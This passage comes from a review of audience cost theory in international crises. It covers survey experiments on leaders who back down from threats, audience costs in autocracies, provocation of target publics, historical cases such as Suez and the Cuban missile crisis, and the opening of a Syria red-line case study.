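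If competence is a large part of it, this might help explain the British result. A raid that hits its target gives voters evidence that the government can act competently, even if it goes no further, while an empty threat gives them none.

### Excuses that work

The most surprising figure in the table is the 65% approval for a president who threatened force, sent none and cited new information. That is 14 points higher than approval for a president who stayed out from the start. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a similar pattern in 2012. In their experiment, 39% approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down because of new information, and 33% approved of one who never got involved, but that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

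The excuse is strong enough to reverse the president's incentives. Once he has made the threat, 53% approve if he fights, 24 points more than the 29% who approve if he backs down without an explanation. If he backs down and cites the new information, 65% approve, 12 points more than if he fights. The same threat may or may not commit him to fighting, depending on whether he can give a reason that voters accept.

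Respondents in the experiment read that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. Nobody in the story disputed either claim, so respondents had little choice but to accept them. Levy and colleagues later tested the two separately and found that each reduced the audience cost, the new information by slightly more. A real president would face opponents who asked why he hadn't known this before he made the threat, and perhaps officials who leaked a different assessment, so the 65% is probably close to the best he could hope for.

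The excuse helped less when a president had promised to stay out and then went in. It raised his rating to about that of a president who had threatened force from the start, but no higher. One possible reason is that people already assumed he had new information. Among respondents who read nothing about new information, those who saw the president enter a war were 8 points more likely to assume he had received some than those who saw him back down. Levy and colleagues also suspect that people hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", whereas the threat in the story specified what would trigger American action.

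In two large experiments with representative samples of Americans, Trager and Vavreck found that presidents lost less support for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one. They illustrate the difference with two real statements. President George H. W. Bush said in 1990 that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", which left open what he would do about it. President Kennedy, announcing the blockade of Cuba, said ships carrying offensive weapons would "be turned back", so the public would have known at once if he had let one through.

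So a president can choose how firmly to commit himself before any fighting starts, even if moving troops makes little difference. He can probably do the same after a strike through the wording of his claim of responsibility.

The evidence suggests that party loyalty does not protect a leader from his own supporters' disapproval when he backs down. Trager and Vavreck found no partisan effect on the basic audience cost. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the transition after the 2016 election, when polarization was much sharper. Republicans and Democrats imposed about equal audience costs on Donald Trump for backing down from a threat. It helped him to explain that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this explanation.

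### From approval ratings to decisions in a crisis

Whether an audience cost could push a leader into war depends on how voters would judge the war. Levy and colleagues left the war's outcome out of their scenario, but Trager and Vavreck asked respondents to judge presidents who stayed out, won a concession, backed down, fought successfully or fought unsuccessfully. As the models assume, a concession produced the highest approval. But backing down from a threat could reduce approval so much that a president would have done better to fight an unsuccessful war.

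This is the strongest experimental support for lock-in, but the same threat may lock in some presidents much more than others. The president's party did not affect how people judged an empty threat, but it did affect how they judged the alternatives. Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republican ones after a lost war, while Republicans had higher approval after a peaceful outcome, specifically among independent voters. A Democrat facing a critical opposition in Congress could gain by fighting a losing war instead of staying out.

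Leaders seem to expect audience costs. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave 47 members of the British House of Commons a version of the invasion story and asked how most British voters would react. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. Because the sample is small, the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but even 19 points is substantial.

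The members were less sure that democracy makes backing down riskier for a leader. When Tomz asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power by backing down, 46% said the democratic leader, 32% said the dictator and the rest saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator said that he can't share the blame and needs to look strong. They added that a deposed dictator may well be killed, while a prime minister can retire to the countryside.

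It is harder to say how much a fall in survey approval would matter to a leader. Respondents had read only a short story about one crisis, whereas at an election they would also be thinking about prices, jobs and the other candidate. Davies and Johns found that disapproval of a failed bluff was stronger among politically engaged people, which makes it more likely to affect votes. But Trager and Vavreck cite a study by Chiozza and Goemans (2004) in which democratic leaders lasted no longer in office after winning a war than after losing one. If the outcome of a war makes no visible difference to a leader's survival in office, a broken threat may not make much either. However, leaders probably avoid the wars that would ruin them, which would hide the effect of losing.

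Approval also can't be converted into the units the models use. The models measure an audience cost on the same scale as the disputed prize and the cost of war, while an experiment reports 16 or 22 points of approval. A president a month before an election might do almost anything to avoid losing that much, while one who can't run again might accept it to avoid a war. Experiments of this kind can show that voters prefer a leader who keeps his word, and what weakens that preference, but they can't show how large a loss of approval would make a particular leader prefer to fight. A rival has to guess that from abroad, which is why *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) looks at the problem from the rival's side.

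## What the rival sees, and how a bound leader can be released

An audience cost can deter a rival only if the rival notices it. The models assume that the rival does, because the challenger in them always knows how much the defender would lose by backing down. But in a 2016 experiment by Quek, cited by Takei and colleagues, participants with high resolve were more likely to pay extra to signal it, yet the payments did not change how credible recipients found their threats. If people can miss a sunk cost like these payments, they may miss an audience cost too.

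### The view from the target country

Takei and colleagues reversed the perspective of Tomz's experiment by having respondents judge a foreign leader who had threatened their own country. They preregistered their hypotheses and surveyed 1,404 Americans online in October 2025. Respondents read about a dispute set in 2035, in which Country A objects to an American military base in Country B, its neighbor and rival. Half read that A's leader threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw, and half read that he made no threat.

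A was a democracy in some versions of the story and a dictatorship in others. The researchers also randomly varied A's military strength, motives and interests. They set the dispute in either Europe or the Middle East, because respondents who had to guess the region might have placed a democracy in Europe and a dictatorship in the Middle East.

Respondents first said how likely they thought A was to attack if the Americans stayed. They then read that the United States had announced it would keep the base and that A had done nothing, and said whether they thought A's people approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

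| Effect of the threat, in percentage points | A is a democracy | A is a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought an attack likely, before the outcome | +21.8 | +23.7 |
| Share who thought A's people approved, after A backed down | −27.1 | −30.0 |

Across both kinds of regime, the empty threat caused a 28.6-point drop in the share of respondents who thought A's people approved. So Americans expect a foreign public to mind when its leader backs down. These respondents were guessing how other people would react rather than giving their own opinion, so the figure isn't comparable with the 16 points in Tomz's American experiment. It is more like the British MPs' answers, since they also expected voters to disapprove of an empty threat.

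The experiment doesn't support Fearon's prediction that democracies can signal more clearly, since the differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance. But the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about ten points on each difference, so democracies could still have a modest advantage of seven or eight points on either measure.

Takei and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands effectively. They acknowledge that comparing an empty threat with no threat mixes inconsistency costs with belligerence costs and judgments of competence, but say this doesn't matter when the question is only whether the other side notices a cost. The mixing does matter for whether leaders can tie their hands, because a belligerence cost would give A's leader no reason to attack.

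The experiment also compared a threat with silence, so it didn't test whether a public threat makes an attack seem more likely than a private one does. A private ultimatum delivered by an ambassador might have had the same effect.

### Does it help to go public?

In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), Takei made that comparison with a conjoint experiment on 1,203 Americans, in which respondents judged cases that differed in many features, each chosen at random. A respondent might read about an unpopular leader of a strong country who makes a threat in private, then about a popular leader of a weak country who makes one in public. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate each one's average effect across all the combinations.

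This suits the question well because a government in a real crisis already knows a good deal about its rival's army, interests and politics. An experiment that describes little except the threat may make the threat look more important than it is.

Takei found that public and private threats both made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and that public threats did so slightly more. The effect of a public threat also depended on domestic conditions. He had considered two in particular, how hawkish the country was and how unpopular its leader was. He takes this as evidence that public threats are more credible because of audience costs. That seems reasonable, since a leader's popularity at home should matter much less if a public threat worked only by staking the country's reputation abroad.

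Another conjoint experiment, on the reasons leaders give for their threats, found minimal evidence that making a threat public rather than private matters. Precise threats were more credible than imprecise ones. Trager and Vavreck found that voters are harder on a president who abandons a specific threat, so specific wording, which binds a leader more at home, also seems to persuade people abroad.

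Threats were less credible when leaders justified them by the need to protect a reputation, which fits poorly with audience cost theory. A leader who says he must act or lose his credibility is describing something very close to an audience cost, yet observers believe him less. Perhaps they suspect that a leader with a strong interest in the dispute would have mentioned that instead.

In all these experiments, ordinary citizens stand in for the foreign leaders who would have to read the signal. Takei and colleagues defend this partly on the practical ground that samples of officials are usually too small to detect modest effects. They also cite a study of resolve by Kertzer and others, whose results from an American public sample largely held among members of Israel's parliament. But they also mention Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs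 and intuitions than on an adversary's signals.

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min analyzed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union was trying to push the Western powers out of West Berlin. They compared the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve with Soviet leaders' public statements, private statements and actions. Actions influenced the White House more than statements of either kind, and private statements influenced it more than public ones. Public statements were harder to interpret because officials had to pick the meaningful ones out of a constant stream.

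This evidence comes from one government in one long crisis, and the Soviet leadership may have been unusually talkative. But if the pattern holds more widely, a target will learn more from an air strike than from the statement claiming it, and may also learn more from a private message after the strike than from a press conference.

### Audiences in dictatorships

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that most autocrats, though they don't have to worry about losing an election, depend on powerful insiders who can remove them. Such a leader can generate audience costs if these insiders are able and willing to act together, if they think worse of him for backing down than for never having made the threat, and if foreigners can see that he is vulnerable.

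Acting together is the difficult part of removing a leader. An official who wants the leader gone will want to move only if enough others will join him, because a plotter who moves alone may be shot. To find out, he has to ask around, which is very dangerous if the leader controls the secret police. In 1964, Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev, who had no police force of his own to warn him. They waited until they were sure of support from the KGB and majorities in the party's leading bodies.

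Insiders also need to expect to survive the leader's fall. Nearly all top Soviet officials kept their posts after Khrushchev fell. In Argentina, members of the military junta ousted three leaders between 1976 and 1983 without bringing down the regime. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo and put his relatives in powerful positions. Weeks calls regimes like his personalist, meaning the leader himself controls the security services and decides who gets high office.

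Foreigners need to know only that the insiders could punish the leader, not what the insiders think about a particular dispute. In a stable regime, the insiders' power to punish is often visible. For example, the London *Times* published several articles on Khrushchev's political troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis.

To test the argument, Weeks measured how often targets in military disputes between 1946 and 1999 responded with military action of their own. Targets should resist credible threats less often. The estimates below are for disputes over a government's policy, with other characteristics of the dispute held at typical values.

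| Regime making the challenge | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party regime or monarchy run by a ruling family | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

When Weeks treated all autocracies as one group, targets resisted democracies less often. This advantage disappeared once she separated autocracies by type. Personalist regimes did worse than stable democracies, but single-party regimes did about as well. New democracies also did badly, which she attributes to foreigners not yet knowing whether their leaders would have to answer to anyone.

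These figures are indirect evidence. A target that takes no military action may have ignored a minor incident rather than given in. The disputes also include actual uses of force, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of words. Still, differences in how undemocratic the regimes were can't easily explain the pattern, since Weeks found that personalist regimes were not much more autocratic than the others on the standard scale.

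The American respondents in the Country A experiment read only that the country had a dictator, and they expected his people to disapprove of an empty threat about as much as a democratic public would. If the dictator was like Kim Il Sung, their disapproval could hardly have hurt him, so respondents may have believed in a constraint that didn't exist. A foreign ministry that follows the country closely should be less likely to make that mistake, and Weeks's results suggest that governments can tell which dictators are constrained.

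Ordinary people in autocracies seem to dislike broken threats. In *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, Li and Chen (2021) ran survey experiments with 5,375 adults in single-party China. They found that people substantially disapproved of the government when it made empty threats and commitments, especially if they worried about China's international reputation. Li and Chen also collected qualitative evidence that Chinese citizens find ways to express discontent over foreign policy.

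How this disapproval affects a leader is less clear. In Weeks's account, the people who can punish him are senior officials, and none of them took the survey. Public anger could still lead them to punish him, for instance if rivals in the party used it against him or if officials feared unrest. Foreigners would find this pressure harder to observe than an approaching election.

The Chinese government can also look tough without committing itself. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government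 never carried out.

Bluster therefore benefits the government that uses it, because it earns approval whether or not action follows. Even a government with no intention of fighting would like that approval, so a rival learns nothing about resolve from bluster. Weiss and Dafoe also found that a government could gain approval for present restraint by promising future success. A leader who says that China's time will come can back down more easily.

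In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston used a survey experiment to test whether a Chinese leader could make a retreat more acceptable to a nationalist public. They found that he could reduce popular opposition, for instance by appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country or by accepting United Nations mediation. As with the American president who cites new information, his audience costs depend on the reason he gives. A well-informed rival would consider these options when deciding how seriously to take his threat.

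### When a threat hardens the target

A public threat also reaches the people of the country it targets and may make them more determined to resist. Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang call this provocation in *Coercion and Provocation* (2021). Threats and attacks often seem to strengthen a target's resolve, although they ought to weaken it by making resistance more harmful to the target.

Provocation is hard to demonstrate from history because a country that resists after an attack may have been going to resist anyway, or may have learned from the attack that its enemy was more dangerous than it had thought. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang used survey experiments to separate provocation from these other explanations. One technique was to describe a crisis in which chance decided whether the provocative event took place, so that respondents had less reason to infer anything else about the rival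 from it. They found strong evidence that provocation occurs, and weaker evidence that concern for reputation and honor causes it.

Even slight humiliation can weaken deterrence considerably. In the island game of Sawada and colleagues, a challenger facing a defender that is certain to fight goes ahead only if the island is worth more than 1 to it. Suppose the defender's public vow makes staying away humiliating, which lowers the challenger's payoff by 0.1, compared with 0.4 for war. The challenger now goes ahead if the island is worth more than 0.75. The share of challengers that cannot be deterred rises from a third to half, so a defender that has locked itself in faces a 50% chance of war.

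A weak defender that foresaw this would not make the vow. Half the time it would keep the island and gain 0.8, and half the time it would fight and lose 1.02, which is worse on average than giving up the island quietly. Leaders who misjudge how their words will sound to the other public are in more danger, because they make the vow anyway.

Kurizaki's model suggests that private threats avoid some of this, because the target's leaders can give way before their public has a reason to be angry. A bombing is much harder to hide from the public than an ultimatum, but people may not know who carried it out, or may have no official statement to confirm it. A public claim removes this uncertainty, and if people are provoked because their honor is offended, it may also add an insult.

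### Letting the other leader go

A foreign government can influence how another country's voters judge their leader's retreat, though it usually can't buy those voters off. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) presents this influence as the natural reply to tying hands. One state commits itself to gain an advantage in a dispute, and its rival tries to weaken that commitment before being harmed by it.

Suppose a leader has claimed a strike on a missile plant and promised to bomb any replacement, and the target country starts to rebuild. If it invites inspectors in and announces that the new plant will make tractors, the leader can tell voters that his warning worked. If it instead parades new missiles on the anniversary of the raid, he will find it much harder to do nothing. His promise and his voters are the same in both cases, but the target's behavior changes how much doing nothing would hurt him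 politically.

The difference could be large. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, citing new information more than doubled approval of a president who failed to carry out a threat. A rival is well placed to supply new information, and a public act, such as opening the plant, would be harder for the leader's critics to dispute than a secret intelligence report. But in that experiment the information came from the president's own side. Voters might be less impressed by a gesture from an enemy, which could be a trick.

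A release only has to bring the audience cost below the point of lock-in, which in the island game is 1.02 for a weak defender. Suppose the challenger can make a gesture that reduces the audience cost to 0.6 without lowering its own payoff. The weak defender then prefers to concede. The challenger gets the island without a war, so it is better off too.

If neither side had expected the gesture to be possible, the chance of war falls from 33% to 17%, because only resolved defenders still fight. If both sides expected from the start that it would be possible, they behave as if the audience cost had been 0.6 all along. The chance of a challenge then rises from 33% to 74%, and the chance of war falls only to 29%.

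A more generous gesture could cause additional wars. If both sides know that the challenger can reduce the audience cost to 0.1, the challenger learns nothing from the vow and the chance of war rises to 40%. Crises become more attractive to start when everyone knows the leader can be released, even though they are also easier to end.

In most of the models, a leader either fixes the size of the audience cost when he speaks or faces one that grows at a known rate. If his rival can raise or lower that cost afterwards, the leader's words alone no longer determine how firmly he is committed.

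A rival's gesture usually carries political risk, because the target's leader has to make it in front of his own public. The attacker's voters also have to see it if it is to help the attacker. An angry public in the target country may regard inspectors at a bombed plant as a surrender. The claim that binds the attacker therefore also provokes the people whose leader would have to release him. The two governments may be able to agree on a gesture in private and give it a more dignified public form. The target could also retaliate in a limited way, with advance notice, which lets its leader claim to have answered the attack and gives the attacker a reason to stop.

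## Do public threats work? The record of past crises

Survey respondents disapprove of leaders who make empty threats, but surveys can't show whether fear of that disapproval has ever decided a real crisis. Historians can look for evidence of this in polls, speeches and government records. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state and found hardly any. In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and also found little evidence.

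Snyder and Borghard accept that a leader may suffer politically for failing to carry out a threat. They think the harm is small and rarely affects anyone's decisions, partly because leaders seldom make the kind of threat the theory is about. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that committed a government to something it wasn't already committed to. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be. Those who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

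Vague threats are sensible because a leader in a crisis is still finding out how far his rival will go. They also leave him excuses for not following through. He can say that the rival's new weapons are not the kind he warned about, or that boycotting the Olympics was the response he had in mind.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters judge a policy mainly by whether they agree with it. If voters never wanted a war, they are relieved when the leader drops his threat. If they feel another country has humiliated them, they are angry with a leader who does nothing, even if he never threatened to act.

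The clearest proof of an audience cost would be a public that opposed using force but still turned on its leader for failing to carry out his threat to use it. A hawkish public can't provide this proof, because it would have punished inaction even if he had made no threat. The rival's records should also show that it looked into the leader's position at home and concluded that he would suffer for backing down.

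Snyder and Borghard picked crises where they thought the theory was most likely to hold, such as those with a clear ultimatum and a show of force. They left out cases with heavy fighting, because a leader who stops after a battle may have learned that he would lose. It is also hard to tell whether a leader who claims responsibility for one air strike and never orders another was bluffing or learned something from the first.

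### The Suez ultimatum

In July 1956, after the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam, President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had been running. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt to give them a pretext for seizing the canal.

Israel attacked on October 29. Britain and France then demanded that both armies withdraw ten miles from the canal within 12 hours, and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions guarding it. Otherwise, they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance".

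Nasser refused. British and French forces bombed Egyptian airfields and, after several days, held only a small area at the northern end of the canal. The pound was already in trouble, and the United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars from the International Monetary Fund. Britain and France declared a ceasefire and began to withdraw on November 6.

The two governments made a very clear threat and openly used force, but they stopped well short of carrying the threat out. These Gallup polls from 1956 show that the British public had opposed the idea beforehand.

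| When | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | If talks fail, use military action, or only economic and political action? | 33% military | 47% economic and political |
| September | Give Egypt an ultimatum, then send troops? | 34% | 49% |
| November 1–2 | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
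| December | Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

If voters had minded the broken ultimatum, support for Prime Minister Anthony Eden should have fallen after the ceasefire. In August, 59% approved of his handling of the situation. In mid-November, 53% agreed with how he had handled it, though the pollsters had worded the question differently. His government easily won a confidence vote in December. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though some hawkish colleagues may have gently encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election.

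Eden did face fierce criticism. The Labour Party attacked him for using force at all, and critics also attacked him for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. Some Conservatives wanted to keep fighting, but they had wanted a hard line since the crisis began. Snyder and Borghard found that even these critics did not argue that the retreat would make other countries doubt British threats in general.

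These polls can't rule out a modest audience cost. More people supported the military action in December than while it was happening, so opinion may have been moving in Eden's favor for other reasons. He also had a good excuse, because Britain's most powerful ally had threatened its currency. Levy and colleagues found in an experiment that a good excuse can erase the audience cost, so Eden's survival doesn't prove that voters would have forgiven him without one.

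Voters may also have thought that he had partly kept his word. Snyder and Borghard reject this explanation because nobody in Britain claimed the operation had carried out the threat, and because Tomz's American respondents punished a retreat more severely after a token use of force. But among Davies and Johns's British respondents, limited force tended to reduce the punishment, and Suez fits that result fairly well. Suez may therefore show only that British voters forgive a retreat that follows limited force, rather than that they ignore broken threats in general.

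The evidence from Egypt is worse for the theory. Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but according to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, he dropped the plan after seeing films of a huge antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square. In Fearon's theory, having to answer to the public should have made Eden's threat more believable, but the public's visible opposition to the war made it less so. This fits an alternative theory by Kenneth Schultz, in which a democracy's threats are credible when the opposition party supports them.

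In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29% in July to 39% the following March. People who wanted to keep fighting couldn't easily blame him, because the British cabinet had decided to stop without consulting him and France could not continue alone. A government that attacks with an ally can blame the ally for a retreat, so claiming responsibility jointly may commit it less than claiming responsibility alone.

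### When the public is already angry

President Jimmy Carter lost support over the American diplomats whom Iranian students took hostage in November 1979. But by January 1980, 58% of Americans already thought he should have acted more strongly, and he did not say until April that some sort of military action would be the next step if new sanctions failed. A week later, he launched a rescue mission but had to abort it. By June, 74% of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively.

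Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public punished Carter for incompetence and for being weaker than it wanted. They found no direct complaints about a gap between his threats and his actions. They acknowledge, though, that pollsters never asked specifically about this gap, so it is hard to know how much it mattered.

Carter also announced the failed raid in terms that committed him to very little. He told the country that it had been a humanitarian mission and was not directed against Iran. This left him free to take no further military action, and he took none. But the wording did little to help him with voters. In one poll, 70% said he had been right to try the rescue and should try again.

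The Cuban missile crisis offers the best evidence of a leader worrying about an audience cost. On September 4, 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. On October 16, after learning that it had, he half-joked in a recorded meeting that he should have said he didn't care, then added more seriously that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. A week later, he agreed with his brother Robert that he would have been impeached if he hadn't acted.

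Kennedy may have been thinking mostly of the Soviets when he spoke of risks. Americans already wanted tougher action against Cuba before the warning, and Kennedy issued it largely because of their pressure. He might have been in nearly as much trouble if he had said nothing. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the warning had promised only that the United States would act, so a blockade would satisfy it.

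Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have given little thought to any of this. Long before the warning, his foreign minister had told him that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States, but he went ahead. Snyder and Borghard find it hard to argue that he later withdrew the missiles because of Kennedy's audience costs.

In other crises, the public disliked the threat itself. Fearon used President Clinton's mobilization against Haiti in 1994 as an example of tying hands, but only 31% of Americans supported the intervention, and support rose only to 41% after it succeeded. Clinton could probably have called it off without much trouble. Haitian opponents seemed to think so. They gathered at the dock and shouted "Mogadishu!", a reference to his withdrawal from Somalia after light casualties. Haiti's leaders gave in anyway, but they faced overwhelming force.

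President Eisenhower had a similar problem in 1955, when China was shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalists. He said the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons to defend them. The protests at home and abroad were so loud that he sent an admiral to suggest that the Nationalists leave. China eventually backed down even though the American public was visibly divided.

India's border war with China in 1962 comes closest to lock-in. In September 1959, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's correspondence with China about their disputed border and portrayed China to Parliament as a bully. He is said to have told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he gave up the territory. India moved troops forward, neither side gave way, and in October 1962 China attacked and drove the Indian forces out. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued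 that Nehru was trapped by public passions he had helped to arouse.

Snyder and Borghard disagree. Nehru had taken a hard line all along, and he ordered the crucial troop movements at the end of 1960, after public interest in the border had died down. Both he and the public wrongly expected India to win. Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was an aggressor, and Nehru's credibility had little to do with it.

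This last argument depends on a narrow definition of audience costs. Indians knew nothing about the dispute until Nehru published the letters, so he could probably have made concessions before then with much less trouble. The extra damage from conceding after publication is an audience cost if the term covers any harm a leader would have avoided by never taking a public stand, but not if it covers only punishment for failing to carry out a threat, as Snyder and Borghard prefer.

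The broader definition is probably more useful when a leader claims an attack. By announcing that he has bombed a missile plant, he tells voters about a danger they may never have heard of and gives them reasons to fear the country that built the plant. If it reopens, they may demand another strike because they now believe the danger is real, even if they don't care whether he is consistent.

Public anger can help a government as well as trap it. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, reconstructs the 2012 crisis in which China seized Scarborough Shoal, a South China Sea reef that the Philippines also claimed. He finds that a wave of online nationalism in China helped deter the Philippines from resisting. Snyder and Borghard's search excluded this case because they looked only at democracies threatening authoritarian states.

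### Costs that leaders avoid

Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs matter mainly because they deter leaders from bluffing. Suppose a hundred leaders are tempted to bluff, and eighty of them would lose office if they were caught. Those eighty don't bluff. The other twenty do, and those who get caught suffer little. A historian who studied every failed bluff would conclude that voters don't punish bluffing, even though fear of punishment had stopped eighty leaders from trying it. This selection problem affects any study that looks only at the threats leaders chose to make.

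Snyder and Borghard think this reply goes too far. A threat can reveal resolve only if the leader takes some risk by making it, and leaders are sometimes caught bluffing. The island game suggests that both sides are partly right. When the audience cost in the game is moderate, some weak defenders bluff and are punished, so historians should find examples. When it is very large, weak defenders either stay silent or fight, so nobody is punished for bluffing. A record with no punished bluffs could therefore mean that audience costs are very large or that they don't exist.

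Gartzke and Lupu raise a different objection in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, that leaders may leave no record of what they were doing. A leader who plans to commit himself through a public promise has good reason not to write the plan down, because voters who found out might not punish him for breaking the promise. He may also sense, without ever putting it into words, that breaking a promise would hurt him. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence about his intentions.

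They also object to how both historical studies chose their crises. Studying crises where audience costs seem most likely to appear is a reasonable way to find out whether they usually matter in such crises, but it can't show that leaders are unable to use them. Neither study examined cases where a leader considered making a public commitment and decided against it, which might have revealed what leaders thought such a commitment would do.

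Newspapers also have limits as evidence. Gartzke and Lupu, citing Slantchev, point out that leaders can't create much of an audience cost if the media don't tell voters what those leaders promised. Poor reporting would then weaken the mechanism in some crises. In others, historians could miss the mechanism if voters learned of a promise in ways the newspapers didn't record.

If every gap in the evidence could be explained away like this, nobody could test the theory. Gartzke and Lupu, who are ambivalent about audience costs, concede that critics can fairly count the difficulty of testing against the theory. But their explanations for the missing evidence apply mainly to the leader who makes the threat. The rival has no similar reason to hide what it thinks. If Nasser's advisers had believed that Eden was trapped, they could have said so freely in their memoranda, and Heikal could have in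 his memoirs.

The rival's records are therefore a fairer test, and so far they give the theory little support. There is no evidence that Nasser considered Eden's audience costs. In Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin crisis, Soviet public statements influenced the White House less than private statements or actions did. That result may be weaker evidence about democracies' threats, since American officials were judging a leader who answered mainly to other party officials.

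### Counting threats

Statistical studies can cover far more crises without relying on memoirs. Several early ones seemed to support Fearon, finding, for instance, that democratic leaders were less likely to back down and that targets were less likely to resist democracies. But democracies might get these results because they are better at choosing whom to threaten, or because their open politics let a rival see when the country is united behind a policy. Gartzke and Lupu add that whatever makes a country democratic might also make it more successful in crises.

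A more basic problem with the data was that the standard databases are full of disputes in which no leader made a relevant threat, as Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). A border skirmish that ends without anyone making a threat is not evidence of whether threats work. When Downes and Sechser used data on actual coercive threats instead, they found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other governments.

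This is strong evidence against a general democratic advantage, but it doesn't show that audience costs are unimportant. If some autocrats can generate them too, as Weeks argued, comparing democracies with all other states could show little difference even when audience costs matter in both groups.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs without relying on that comparison. They assumed that states behave as in their model of repeated confrontations, then worked out which audience costs would best explain the disputes between 1993 and 2007. The estimates varied with a country's press freedom, how it appointed and removed its leaders, and whether it had a history of rivalry with other states.

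They found that higher audience costs encourage a state to start disputes but are associated with fewer wars overall, probably because rivals back down more often when they expect the state to stand firm.

The finding is encouraging for governments that want to make credible threats, but it depends on the model being roughly right. The method assumes that audience costs exist and estimates how large they would have to be to explain the disputes. If a state stands firm because its citizens care deeply about a piece of land, the estimate could wrongly count some of that resolve as an audience cost. Historians faced the same difficulty with Carter and Kennedy.

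### How much silence in the archives proves

Shiping Tang's *The Empirical Evidence of Audience Costs Theory* (2026) reviews the case evidence using Bayesian logic. It compares how likely each piece of evidence would be if the theory were true with how likely it would be if the theory were false. This comparison matters for the dispute between the historians and their critics.

Suppose a researcher first thinks it equally likely that audience costs shape all crises of a certain kind or none of them. If they do, the leader's papers will show it in 30% of those crises. If they don't, a stray remark will misleadingly suggest it in 5%. One crisis with nothing in the papers should lower the researcher's confidence that audience costs matter only from 50% to 42%. Twelve such crises should lower it to about 3%.

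But if leaders are as guarded as Gartzke and Lupu suspect, perhaps their papers would reveal this kind of motive only 10% of the time. Twelve crises with no such evidence would then leave the researcher's confidence at 34%. If one of the twelve included a recording like Kennedy's, it would go back up to 52%. So a dozen cases could nearly settle the question or provide almost no useful evidence, depending on how often leaders reveal such motives.

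The example is too simple in one respect, because audience costs might matter in a few crises and not in others. A dozen cases with no evidence of audience costs count heavily against the claim that these costs are usually decisive, which is close to what Fearon argued in 1994, but much less against the claim that a leader can sometimes commit himself by making a public threat.

Researchers still debate the gap between correlations and mechanisms, which appears in the subtitle of Hiroyuki Hoshiro's 2026 review, *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory*. Sawada and colleagues, who cite both reviews, consider the evidence consistent with audience costs but see less evidence on whether these costs are usually large enough to make a leader fight when he would otherwise concede. If they usually aren't, many public threats probably fall in the range where the island game predicts bluffing. Rivals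 then have good reason to test threats, and will sometimes test one that the government intends to carry out.

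## Syria, 2012 to 2018: a threat not carried out, then two claimed strikes

A public commitment may make a leader more likely to act (a binding effect) and may change what the target does (a deterrent effect). In audience cost theory, the binding effect produces the deterrent effect. The American dispute with Syria over chemical weapons is a good case for checking each effect separately. President Barack Obama made a threat and didn't carry it out, while his successor, Donald Trump, bombed Syria twice and claimed responsibility both times.

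### The red line

On August 20, 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, a reporter asked Obama whether he envisioned using the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. According to PolitiFact's transcript of the exchange, Obama answered that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line and change his calculations. He promised "enormous consequences" but didn't say what they would be. The next day, the Los Angeles Times article *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) reported his answer as a red line for military intervention.

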